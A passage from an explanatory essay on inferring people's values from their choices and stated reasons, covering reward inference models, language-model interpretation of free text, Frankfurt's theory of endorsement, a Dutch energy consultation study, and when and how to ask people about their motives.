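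Morikawa and colleagues did not report a test of whether the trips and the survey have the same weights, but their published figures are enough to calculate one. The log likelihood, which is higher when the fit is better, is −149.25 for the trips and −271.18 for the survey when each has its own weights, a total of −420.43. It falls to −427.59 when they share weights. Twice the difference is 14.3, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 7.8 for the three free parameters that sharing removes, and so is evidence against shared weights.

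This suggests that the two sources should not have shared all their weights. However, the test treats every answer as independent, and the 434 answers came from at most 114 people, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. The survey data also left out rail passengers, who may simply value their time differently from bus passengers and drivers.

Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, object to the common assumption that a person's repeated survey answers are independent of each other and of her actual choice. She may favour the option she already uses out of habit, or turn against it out of frustration. The researchers built a model that allows for such links and for differences between people, and applied it to commuters in six Australian cities. The model fitted better than the usual method, but the researchers found no significant effect of actual choices on stated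 ones, and no serious difference in scale between the two kinds of data.

These surveys record what people say they would choose, not why. An economist can put a hypothetical choice between tariffs into the same equation as a real one because each tariff has a price and a quantity of carbon. A stated reason such as "for the climate" has neither, so it cannot be entered in the same way.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

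Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to put words, actions and survey choices into one equation. They treat every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that she preferred it to stop. To make the comparison, the robot needs a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into behaviour. "Off" translates into standing still, and doing nothing translates into whatever the robot was about to do. The probability that the person picks option c is then

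P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where C is the set of options, r is the person's reward function, β is the reliability of her choice, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is the formula for noisy rationality again, applied to anything she might do or say.

When someone speaks, the options are the things she could have said. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "do not go into the water", but a speaker who wanted that would have told it to stay put. Similarly, if the woman says "for the climate" when she could easily have said "for both reasons", her answer is some evidence against a mixed motive, but not if she had to tick one of two boxes.

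Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β. They note that this requires the pieces to be independent once we know what the person wants. Ten copies of the same answer, for example, are not independent in this sense.

The framework fits instructions better than explanations. It assumes that the speaker picks the words that lead to the behaviour she wants, which is reasonable when she is telling a robot to avoid a rug. When she explains her heating to a visitor, she may pick the words that make her look best. An analyst could add the visitor's approval to her reward function, but would need to know how much she values that approval.

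### The wrong set of options

An analyst has to guess what else a person could have done, and the guess may be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

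In the worst case, a mistake about someone's options leads an analyst to infer the opposite of their preference. Suppose the woman can't afford to heat her room above 17 degrees, so her real options are 15, 16 and 17. She picks 17 because she likes warmth. An analyst who thinks she chose between 17 and 21 sees her pick the coldest option and concludes that she likes the cold.

Freedman and colleagues produced this error in simulations of a robot that watched a person cross a grid containing lava. They measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot did after learning with the wrong set of options than with the right one. Average regret was highest, at 2.059, when the best route was not among the person's options and the robot both included routes she could not take and left out some that she could. It was 0.228 when the robot included all her real options along with some false ones, and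 about zero when the person's set and the robot's set only partly overlapped but both contained the best route. Median regret was zero in every condition, so the high average came from a few very bad results. They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

A small mistake about how someone thinks can cause large errors in the preferences a robot infers. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a square marked as the goal, although a route that avoided both the lava and the goal would have suited her better. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected that route, so it got her preferences badly wrong.

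### Misjudged reliability

An analyst can also misjudge how reliable the woman's answers are. The table repeats the heating calculation with different probabilities that a thrifty woman says "for the climate". The other figures stay the same.

| Chance that a thrifty woman says "for the climate" | Climate after her answer | Climate after the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
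| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

An analyst who trusts her almost completely will still think she acts for the climate after she has stopped turning the heating down.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, found that overestimating a person's reliability does more damage than underestimating it. If a robot sets β, the assumed reliability, too high, it treats each mistake as a deliberate choice, and the probability it gives to what the person really wants falls exponentially as β rises. If it sets β too low, it learns more slowly but can still correct its estimate. Underestimating can also do harm, because a robot that underrates one kind of feedback may ask for a worse kind instead.

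They recommend estimating β separately for each kind of feedback. In their simulations, they gave a simulated person a known goal, recorded how she pursued it, and found the β that best fitted her choices. This reduced errors when she was short-sighted, but not when she was too optimistic about the results of her actions. They also ran a study in which seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β helped with the steering, which was difficult, but made little difference to the comparisons, which people got nearly right anyway. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

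Stated reasons are harder to calibrate than behaviour, because a researcher can give someone a goal, such as reaching a coloured square, but can't give her a value, such as thrift, and then ask her to explain her choices. One option is to test her on a task where the researcher can infer how she weighs attributes from her choices alone, such as the choice between rental homes that Morris and colleagues used, and compare those weights with the ones she reports. Accuracy varied widely between their participants, so it would be useful to test each person. But someone who accurately reports how she weighs attributes in a table may still be wrong about her reasons for a habit at home.

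Adding more kinds of evidence does not guarantee a better estimate. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and descriptions, and averaged the reward functions that a program learned from each. The average did as well as the best single kind of feedback on one simulated walking task, but no better than a typical kind on another, even when less certain estimates had less weight.

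### Language models as interpreters of free text

The calculation so far assumes that the woman says exactly "for the climate". She is more likely to say something like "there's no point burning all that gas for one person", which fits either motive. The analyst needs the probability of those words under each explanation, which a language model can estimate. The analyst could describe one woman who acted to save money and another who acted for the climate, have the model estimate how likely each would be to say this, and use only the ratio of the two probabilities.

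Asking the model directly for the woman's most likely motive is simpler, but it can lead the analyst to count the prior twice. Suppose the model starts with a 70% probability that her motive is climate, based on similar people. If her answer favours climate by 3 to 1, the model will report a probability of 0.875. An analyst who treats that figure as the effect of her words alone counts a stereotype about people like her as something she said.

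In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested how much language models can learn about a person's values from her own statements. They turned answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, into sentences such as "I feel very secure these days". A model read up to 200 sentences that one person had endorsed, then predicted which of several other sentences that person would endorse. The table gives results for 800 people, including results from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

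| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with only demographic details | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer among other respondents | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

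The person's statements helped, but GPT-4o with 200 of them did slightly worse than a rule that ignored the person and guessed the majority answer. The comparison is a little unfair, because both simple rules used the answers of tens of thousands of other people, which GPT-4o did not have. When Jiang and colleagues trained a much smaller model on such data, its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 73.6%. Much of the original shortfall therefore seems to have come from missing information about which values go together in the population, which survey data can supply through the prior. Newer models may also do better than those tested.

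Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, worked in the opposite direction, from values to behaviour. They told seven language models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or another of Schwartz's ten values, then gave them questionnaires about charity, personality and everyday conduct. The models' answers linked values to behaviours in a pattern fairly similar to the one found in human studies, with an average correlation of 0.59.

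This is encouraging for the Bayesian model, which needs the probability of an action given a value. But the result concerns averages over simulated populations, and a model could match those and still be wrong about one woman's response to a gas bill. The correlation also fell to 0.415 when the researchers replaced the description of the value with a completed values questionnaire, although some models did better than others. Inferring values from someone's answers seems to be harder for these models than acting on a value named in the prompt.

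Understanding her words perfectly would not show whether they were true. Human raters found explanations of swapped photographs as certain and detailed as explanations of real choices, and a language model has the same transcript to work with. The model can help establish that she means the climate, but the analyst needs other evidence to estimate how likely a thrifty woman would be to say the same.

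## When stated reasons contradict choices

The woman who said she turned her heating down "for the climate" stopped turning it down when gas became cheaper, even though burning it still released as much carbon. An analyst can use Bayes' rule to weigh her answer against her behaviour, but can't choose sensible probabilities without knowing what such a conflict might mean.

### What a conflict can mean

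Liscio and colleagues distinguish between conflicts caused by mistakes in the estimate and real inconsistencies between a person's choices and her stated reasons. The heating case has at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What might have happened | What follows about her values |
|---|---|---|
| Misread text | She wrote "there's no point burning all that gas", meaning the cost, and the analyst took it as a remark about the climate | She cares about money, as her words and her log both show |
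| Wrong assumption about which values an option serves | Her supplier began advertising "green gas" when it cut the price, and she believes that heating no longer does any harm | She may care about the climate as much as she said |
| Constraint | Her landlord has taken control of the thermostat | The recent log is no evidence either way |
| Weakness of will | She still thinks she should turn the heating down, but gives in now that a warm room costs so little | She cares about the climate, but this does not always move her |
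| Confabulation | She acted to save money all along and sincerely believed otherwise | Thrift moved her, whatever she says |

The woman has not contradicted herself if the analyst misread her or misjudged the options. Such mistakes are common enough to check for first. Liscio and colleagues trained a language model to find values in short Dutch texts, and it scored 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. The model was tiny by current standards, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes.

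Weakness of will and confabulation are harder to tell apart, because both produce the same warm evenings in the log. Researchers call professing a value without acting on it the value–action gap. Regret the next morning would be evidence for weakness of will, though someone who is wrong about her own motives may also sincerely regret her lapses.

Some apparent conflicts arise because one value outweighs another. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) imagines a user called Alice who raises privacy whenever her friends discuss careless sharing on social media. She still posts a photograph of her conference talk, because on that occasion social recognition matters more to her. Taken together, her comments and her post show that she values privacy but does not always put it first.

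An analyst often can't tell which explanation for a contradiction is right, and an automatic system needs a rule for these cases. It could trust the person's choice, her stated reason, or what she endorses on reflection, or it could ask her to resolve the conflict.

### Trusting the choice

The usual argument for trusting choices is that they involve giving something up. A woman who keeps her room at 17 degrees gives up warmth, but she can say she does it "for the climate" without giving up anything. Trusting her choices also avoids a kind of condescension. An assistant that changed her thermostat setting because of something she once said would be putting an interpretation of her words above her own decision.

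Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but they concede that the assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences has been "wildly successful" and underlies modern economics. They also accept the assumption for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will usually trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

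Because people's mistakes are often systematic, one proposal is to model people as resource-rational, which means treating apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and attention. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. An analyst should then give more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation. If someone spends an evening comparing heating contracts and picks the low-carbon one, that choice should count as stronger evidence of their values than a quick adjustment of the thermostat.

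This improves on trusting every choice equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may also avoid the problem that simplicity could not solve, which is that the same behaviour fits both a rational person and one who works against her own desires. It would do so through the mild normative assumption that people are roughly sensible given their limits. But if the low-carbon contract is also the cheapest, we can't tell from her evening of deliberation which feature decided her choice.

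### Trusting the stated reason

Siebert and colleagues hold that what someone says matters more than what she does for estimating her values. Following Scheffler, they argue that if Alice never treated online privacy as relevant to any decision, she probably would not value it.

Confabulation threatens this rule, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reasons can justify our actions even if they do not cause them, so a system meant to act on justified grounds can learn from those reasons. Liscio and colleagues similarly treat valuing as a deliberative process, because they want to support public participation and make its results more legitimate. They say they are not modelling how individuals make moral decisions, which Haidt attributes mainly to intuition.

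The reply works, but it changes what the analyst is estimating. A council may reasonably care more about the arguments residents will defend in public than about their private motives, but those arguments are a worse guide to what residents will do. If the woman really acts to save money, a council that believed her answer might offer her a heating system she does not want, one that cuts carbon but costs slightly more to run.

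### Trusting what the person endorses

Someone can do what she wants and still wish she wanted something else. Harry Frankfurt, a philosopher, based a theory on this possibility in his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for that first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt's example of someone with the second-order desire but not the volition is a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug in order to understand them, but does not want the craving to make him take it.

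Frankfurt's best-known examples are drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and she wants to act on the desire to abstain (MIT OpenCourseWare handout). The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. All three could leave the same record of purchases. An assistant that relied on the unwilling addict's purchases would order more of the drug, helping her act on the desire she wants to be rid of.

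Frankfurt drew his distinction to explain what makes someone a person and when her will is free, but it also gives a reason to look beyond a choice and the first explanation of it. Suppose the woman turns her heating up at nine o'clock, correctly says she did it because she was cold, and wishes the cold did not move her so easily. Her behaviour and her stated reason both point to comfort. An observer would have to ask which motive she wants to act on to learn how she regards her desire for comfort.

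It isn't clear why the answer to that question should be final. The Pomona College notes point out that people can also have desires about their second-order desires, and ask why we should stop at the second order. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked what gives higher-order volitions any special relation to oneself. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by decisively committing herself to one desire, which Watson thought arbitrary. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later accepted that this account was flawed and "terribly obscure". Peeters thinks Frankfurt's later attempts stop the regress but still fail to explain what makes someone a person.

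The Pomona College notes also raise the question of whether someone might be freer acting on a desire she wishes she did not have. An example might be a woman whose parents taught her to be ashamed of spending anything on comfort. She may disapprove of wanting a warm room, but her disapproval could come more from her upbringing than from anything she would defend as an adult.

According to Holton's *Identification*, Frankfurt came to understand identifying with a desire as accepting it, which need not involve approving of it. The woman might accept that thrift moves her and still wish she were more public-spirited. An analyst could therefore get different answers from her by asking "Is this reason yours?" and "Do you approve of this reason?", and Frankfurt's earlier and later views would favour different questions.

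AI researchers have similarly proposed satisfying the preferences a person would have if she knew more and had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. If the woman believes her "green gas" releases no carbon and would turn the heating down if she learned otherwise, it seems right to follow the better-informed preference. But values can also drift, or change because someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, and then the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. People can also adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. Someone who has been poor for years may have stopped wanting a warm room, and it is not obvious that an assistant should treat her contentment with the cold as settled.

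In practice, an analyst can usually learn what a person endorses only by asking her, so the evidence is another statement, this time about the kind of person she wants to be. People may have more reason to flatter themselves about that than about why they turned a dial.

### Returning the conflict to the person

The remaining option is to tell the person about the conflict and let her resolve it. Siebert and colleagues imagine a system that asks, "Privacy is more important than social recognition to you. Is that correct?" If the system is wrong about her values, she can correct it. If it is right and her choice does conflict with her reasons, Liscio and colleagues would invite her to reflect, after which she could change her choice or add to her explanation.

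This is particularly useful when a person's values have no settled order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe decisions in three stages. A person judges the options by each of her values separately, tries to weigh those judgements against each other, and then acts. The weighing may fail, as in their example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. She has to live somewhere, but her choice may not show which value she ranks higher, and the reason she gives may mention only one of them. They say a good assistant would recognise that the choice is hard, help her make an informed decision and not pretend to know which option is best.

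However, people tire of being asked questions, and some will leave a consultation that demands too much of them. Asking can also change the answer. In the experiments on choice blindness, people defended moral positions opposite to the ones they had just expressed, so a person asked to confirm a ranking may well do so whether or not it is hers. And if she changes her choice to match her explanation, the analyst can't be sure whether she has found out what she values or just wanted to appear consistent.

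These rules differ partly in what the estimate is for. A gas supplier forecasting demand needs to know what the woman will do, while for an assistant that runs her thermostat, what she endorses matters more. Better probabilities won't resolve this difference, because it comes from choosing which of these facts to estimate.

### A Dutch energy consultation

Siebert, Liscio and their colleagues tested the rule of trusting the stated reason on data from a public consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, publishing a first version in 2022 and an extended one in 2024. The municipality was preparing an energy policy and wanted to avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable-energy projects had met. In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part online. Each had 100 points to distribute among six policies, which the organisers had developed with 45 citizens, and could write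 a motivation for each policy they gave points to. Of these participants, 876 wrote 3,229 motivations. The other 500 wrote none, so a method that relies on motivations cannot infer their values.

Four annotators read the motivations and agreed on a list of 18 values. The researchers kept five that appeared at least 250 times:

- cost-effectiveness, meaning that the project should be profitable and waste no money
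- nature and landscape, including the view of the Frisian countryside
- leadership, meaning that some person or organisation should take charge
- cooperation among residents, groups and organisations
- self-determination, meaning that residents can make their own decisions about renewable energy

They dropped trust, equality and responsibility, among others, so a resident who cared mainly about whether she could trust the energy companies would be misrepresented from the start.

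To infer values from points, the researchers used a value-option matrix to record which values each policy serves. It contains a 1 where a value is relevant to a policy and a 0 where it is not. Every participant started with the same matrix, in which a value counted as relevant if it appeared in at least 20 motivations for that policy across all participants.

| Policy | Average points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
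|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Investment in energy storage | 12.96 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. The area becomes a major energy supplier | 4.71 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

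Building the matrix from people's own words captures links between values and policies that an outsider might miss. Participants mentioned nature and landscape 269 times in support of the fourth policy, despite its large-scale generation, perhaps because concentrating the installations spares other places. But the matrix is crude. Participants mentioned leadership 349 times in support of the first policy and 40 times in support of the second, and the matrix records both as a 1.

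### Five methods for one participant

The method that uses choices alone (method C) adds up, for each value, the points a participant gave to the policies that serve it:

score(v) = Σ VO(v, o) · c(o)

Here VO(v, o) is the matrix entry for value v and policy o, c(o) is the number of points the participant gave to that policy, and the sum runs over the six policies. Suppose someone gives the policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cooperation is relevant to the first, second, third and sixth, so it scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. Ranked by score, the five values are cost-effectiveness (100), cooperation (80), nature and landscape (70), leadership (60) and self-determination (30).

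Method M uses only motivations, not points. It counts how many of a participant's motivations mention each value, so a value mentioned in support of a policy with 5 points counts as much as one mentioned for a policy with 60.

Three other methods combine choices and motivations. The most cautious (method TB) uses motivations only to break ties. If someone gives the policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, leadership and cooperation both score 80. If one of their motivations mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, cooperation ranks higher.

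Method MC lets motivations override choices. Suppose the participant with 80 points for cooperation writes a motivation for the third policy that mentions only leadership, and his other motivations mention no other value. His choices rank cost-effectiveness, cooperation, and nature and landscape above leadership. The method therefore treats these three values as irrelevant to the third policy for him and sets their entries for that policy to 0. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose the 30 points he gave to the policy, while the entry for nature and landscape was already 0.

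| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after method MC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Cooperation falls from second place to fourth. Leadership rises from fourth to third, although its score hasn't changed, because the method can only subtract points from values the participant did not mention. The method attributes every conflict to a wrong assumption about which values the policy serves, but the participant might instead have left out a value or given a reason that did not motivate him.

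Method MO detects conflicts between two motivations. If a participant cites leadership as her reason for supporting the first policy and self-determination for the second, the method treats each value as relevant only to the policy for which she cited it. It therefore removes self-determination from the first policy and leadership from the second. In the example, this would lower leadership from 60 points to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, without changing the order.

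The researchers also ran MO, MC and the tie-breaker one after another. On average, this changed about 5 of the 21 ones in each participant's matrix to zeros.

Choices and motivations differed most on leadership. It tied for last with self-determination in the average ranking from choices alone, but came first in the average ranking from motivations alone.

### Comparison with two judges

Two evaluators who knew about values and about this consultation read a sample of participants' points and motivations, without knowing how the methods worked. For each participant, they compared up to four pairs of values and could answer that one ranked higher, that the two were equal, or "I do not know". They made 1,047 comparisons, and 766 remained after the researchers removed the "I do not know" answers.

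Both judges compared the same pair for the same participant in 269 cases. Although they had the same points and text, they agreed about what the participant valued in 122 of these cases (45%). Cohen's kappa was 0.247, which is conventionally considered "fair", on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers compared the methods with the judges on the 122 cases where the judges agreed. The combined method matched the judges 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. In 2022, Siebert and colleagues had reported a figure of 3.31, using a matrix that wrongly marked cooperation as relevant to the fourth policy. Motivations alone did about as well as the combined method. Method MC also did well, but method MO did slightly worse than choices alone.

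The ratio reflects the weakness of choices alone as much as the strength of the combination. Even if the combined method had matched the judges every time, a ratio of 2.64 would leave choices alone with at most 46 matches out of 122, and guessing at random among the three answers would have produced about 41. One reason for this weakness is that the matrix marks cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so it gets every point a participant spends and always comes first or joint first. A matrix with grades of relevance might have tested the choices more fairly.

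The researchers also chose only pairs that the methods ranked differently. This is a sensible way to tell the methods apart, but it leaves out the pairs on which choices and motivations agreed, where both would have got the same score. The 2.64 therefore does not measure how much motivations would improve the estimate of a typical participant's whole ranking.

### What agreement with the judges measures

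A more serious problem is that the judges read the same written motivations that the methods used. If a resident wrote that she wanted strong leadership when she really wanted someone else to pay, the annotators would have recorded leadership, the methods would have moved it up, and the judges would probably have ranked it highly. The study would then have counted a shared error as a success. The evaluation can test whether a method interprets a participant's text and points as informed readers do, but not whether the text is true, because nobody asked the participants.

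Restricting the comparison to cases where the judges agreed may have made this worse. The judges had no matrix showing which values each policy serves, so they could infer little from 30 points for "the market decides", whereas motivations often mentioned a value outright. They probably agreed most often where the text was explicit, which is also where a method that follows the text does best.

The result for motivations alone also makes it doubtful that combining the two sources helped much. The researchers report only a slight advantage for the combination and say it needs to be confirmed with other data. On average, the two methods produced quite different rankings. Motivations alone put leadership first, while the combined method put it in a near tie for third with self-determination and cooperation. If both methods match the judges about equally well, the judges' answers do little to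 show which ranking of leadership is right.

The study also compared two kinds of statement, one in numbers and one in words, rather than statements with actions. Distributing points forces people to make trade-offs, but the points were not the participants' own money and nobody had to live next to a wind turbine as a result. Economists would classify the points as stated preferences, and the argument that choices deserve trust because people bear the consequences hardly applies.

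Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that third-party judgements limit their results, and say the most effective remedy would be to consult the participants. They also tested a strategy for choosing whom to question first, using the existing annotations in place of live answers. Participants could correct a misreading, but someone who sincerely gave a false reason in the survey would probably confirm it in a follow-up, so participants' agreement would not be enough to validate the method either.

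The researchers could test the methods better by hiding the points a participant gave to one policy, estimating her ranking from everything else, and checking which method best predicts the hidden points. A new consultation could test them further by offering two policies with the same cost and the same effect on the landscape, one run by the municipality and the other by residents. If as many people rank leadership first as method M estimates, those people should give more points to the municipality's version.

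## What to ask, and when to ask it

The answer to a single question can settle a doubt that years of thermostat data leave open. But questions interrupt people, and those who get too many answer carelessly or stop answering, so whether a question is worth asking depends on what the answer would change.

### The value of a question

The value of a question is how much the answer is expected to improve later decisions, minus the burden of interrupting. Suppose an assistant has to choose the woman's gas tariff for next winter, either the cheapest or the one with the lowest emissions. The tariff that fits the value she acts on scores 1, and the other scores 0. If thrift and care for the climate are equally likely to be that value, either choice has an expected score of 0.5.

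The assistant could first ask why she turns her heating down. With the reliabilities used earlier, she says "for the climate" with probability 0.9 when that is true, and "to save money" with probability 0.7 when that is true. An assistant that follows her answer picks the right tariff with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. Her answer raises the expected score by 0.30, so the assistant should ask if the interruption would lower the score by less than that. For the interruption to outweigh the benefit, she would have to prefer a 30-percentage-point higher risk of the wrong tariff to answering the question. Few people would accept that risk to avoid one question, though they might to avoid one every evening.

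A question is useful only if some answer to it would change the decision. In the woman's old house, both motives favour 17 degrees, so an assistant that only sets tonight's temperature gains nothing by asking about her reasons, however unsure of them it is. Asking also doesn't help it choose a tariff if it already gives the climate motive a probability of 0.9. Even if she said "to save money", climate would remain the likelier motive, by odds of 9 to 7, and the assistant would still choose the low-carbon tariff.

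Further questions usually help less than the first. A second, fully independent answer would raise the expected score by 0.06, from 0.80 to 0.86. If there is a 90% chance that the person will just repeat her first answer, the gain is only about 0.006. An assistant that wants to learn more should therefore ask a different question or wait until her circumstances change.

The burden of an interruption is harder to quantify. It depends on what she is doing and how many questions she has already had that week. It also has to be measured in the same units as the benefit, and an assistant that sets it too low will pester her.

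### Choosing the person and the moment

An assistant with one householder has to choose which evening to ask, while a council running a consultation has to choose which residents to ask. The simplest rule is to choose at random. Another is to ask where the estimate is most uncertain, for example when thrift and climate are about equally probable as motives. A third is to ask where words and actions are most inconsistent, such as the first evening when the householder left her heating up after saying she acted for the climate.

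Uncertainty is a good guide to what to ask when all mistakes are equally bad. In the tariff example, asking helps most when the two motives are equally likely, and stops helping once the probability of the climate motive rises above 87.5% or falls below 25%. When some mistakes are worse than others, uncertainty is a poor guide. An assistant may have no idea whether she prefers 17 degrees or 17.5, but it would do better to ask about a new boiler, even if it is already fairly sure of the answer. Inconsistencies are also worth asking about, because they can reveal a mistake in an estimate that looks certain.

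Liscio and colleagues tested an inconsistency rule on the Dutch energy consultation. For each participant, they ranked five values from the points alone and again from the written motivations alone, then selected the people whose two rankings differed most. They measured the difference with the Kemeny distance:

d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼₖ(C) − xⱼₖ(M)|

Here C is the ranking from choices and M the ranking from motivations. The term xⱼₖ is 1 if value j is above value k in a ranking, −1 if it is below, and 0 if the two are tied. Each pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings put it in opposite orders, and 1 if it is tied in only one of them. With five values there are ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

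One participant's points ranked cost-effectiveness first, followed by cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, and self-determination. He mentioned only leadership in his motivations, so the ranking based on them puts leadership first and ties the other four values. Moving leadership above the three values that outranked it adds 6 to the distance between the two rankings. The six pairs among the other four values are ordered in one ranking and tied in the other, which adds another 6, for a total of 12. Half of this distance comes from values he didn't mention rather than from anything he contradicted. Someone who mentioned none of the five values in his motivations could score 10 without contradicting himself.

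The consultation was over, so the researchers simulated the process with the annotators' labels in place of participants' answers. They first trained a language model to recognise values, using the labelled motivations of 10% of the available participants. In each round, the inconsistency rule selected 39 more people, and the researchers added their labelled motivations to the training data. They compared this with choosing 39 people at random and with choosing the 145 motivations whose labels the model was least sure about.

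The inconsistency rule did no better than random selection. All three rules brought the model close to its best accuracy after it had seen about 30% of the motivations, and the estimated value rankings improved at about the same rate. When the model had seen about 15%, choosing uncertain motivations gave slightly worse rankings than the other two rules. The researchers consider this difference too small to support a conclusion.

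Liscio and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the accuracy of the value rankings depended mostly on how well the model labelled the text, and with such a small dataset it learned roughly equally well from any selection. The other is that the distance may be a poor indicator of which people would be most informative. The average distance between a person's two rankings was 8.0, so large differences were common. The rule also tended to select people who had written few motivations, as expected from the calculation above.

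The simulation also measured a different benefit from the one in the tariff example, namely whether labels from the selected people helped the model interpret other people's motivations. A conflict might still be a good reason to question the person who has it, since she can explain it and the annotators can't. A fairer test would question the selected participants and check how much the estimates for those participants improved.

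### Four ways of asking

The wording of a question can matter as much as its timing. The table shows four ways to ask the woman about her heating, with answers she might give if she reported her reason correctly.

| Form | Question | If she acted to save money | If she acted for the climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open why | Why did you turn the heating down? | To burn less gas | To burn less gas |
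| Contrastive | Why did you turn it down and not switch to low-carbon gas at the same price? | Switching would not save anything | I didn't know I could |
| Counterfactual | Would you still turn it down if gas cost almost nothing? | No | Yes |
| Repeated why | Why do you want to burn less gas? | To cut my bill | To cut my emissions |

An open question suggests no answer, so it can bring up a value the analyst had not listed, such as a dread of debt. But the person may also stop at an answer that fits either of the motives the analyst is trying to tell apart.

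A contrastive question asks why she did one thing and not another, and the alternative determines what she talks about. "Why 17 degrees and not 20?" does not show whether she cares about thrift or the climate, because both are reasons to choose 17. "Why 17 and not 15?" would get an answer about comfort. To tell two values apart, the interviewer has to find an alternative that serves one but not the other, which requires a good guess about the values involved.

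A counterfactual question tests for causes directly and is the easiest of the four to score, but the answer is only a prediction. A thrifty woman who thinks of herself as green may sincerely but wrongly predict that she would keep the heating down if it were free.

Laddering, an interview technique from market research, uses repeated why-questions. It is based on means–end theory, which *Perception of Other's Musical Preferences Based on Their Personal Values* (2023) describes as the idea that people choose a product's characteristics as means to their values. The interviewer asks why an attribute of the product matters, then why its consequences matter, until the answer is a value. For the woman, a lower setting is the attribute, burning less gas is a consequence, and thrift or care for the climate is the value.

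*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), the plan for an interview study, says that the interviewer has reached a value when they notice that the why-questions have come to an "end". This leaves a lot to the interviewer's judgement. *Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical tools* (2016) says that the interviewer should help people explore their own reasons without offering opinions, and that a typical laddering interview lasts 60 to 75 minutes. People wouldn't accept an interview that long every time they adjusted a thermostat.

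Language models can run such interviews more cheaply, but they may stop too early. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) had one model interview users about software designs while a second model judged its questions. It was tested in 216 interviews with scripted answers from a reluctant or a terse user. The script repeated an unhelpful answer if the question was too generic, and moved on if the question built on what the user had said. Of these interviews, 99.1% reached a natural end, but the interviewer got the final answer in the script in only 81.0%. An interviewer that just kept asking "why" got it in 72.2%, and often failed because it accepted a short causal answer as the root cause.

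The equivalent mistake in the heating case would be to stop at "to burn less gas". The test is limited evidence about values because almost all the answers came from scripts, and the final "value" in the method closest to traditional laddering was a requirement that software developers could implement. The script contained the sentence the interviewer was looking for, whereas a real person may have no further reason to give.

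### Values cards

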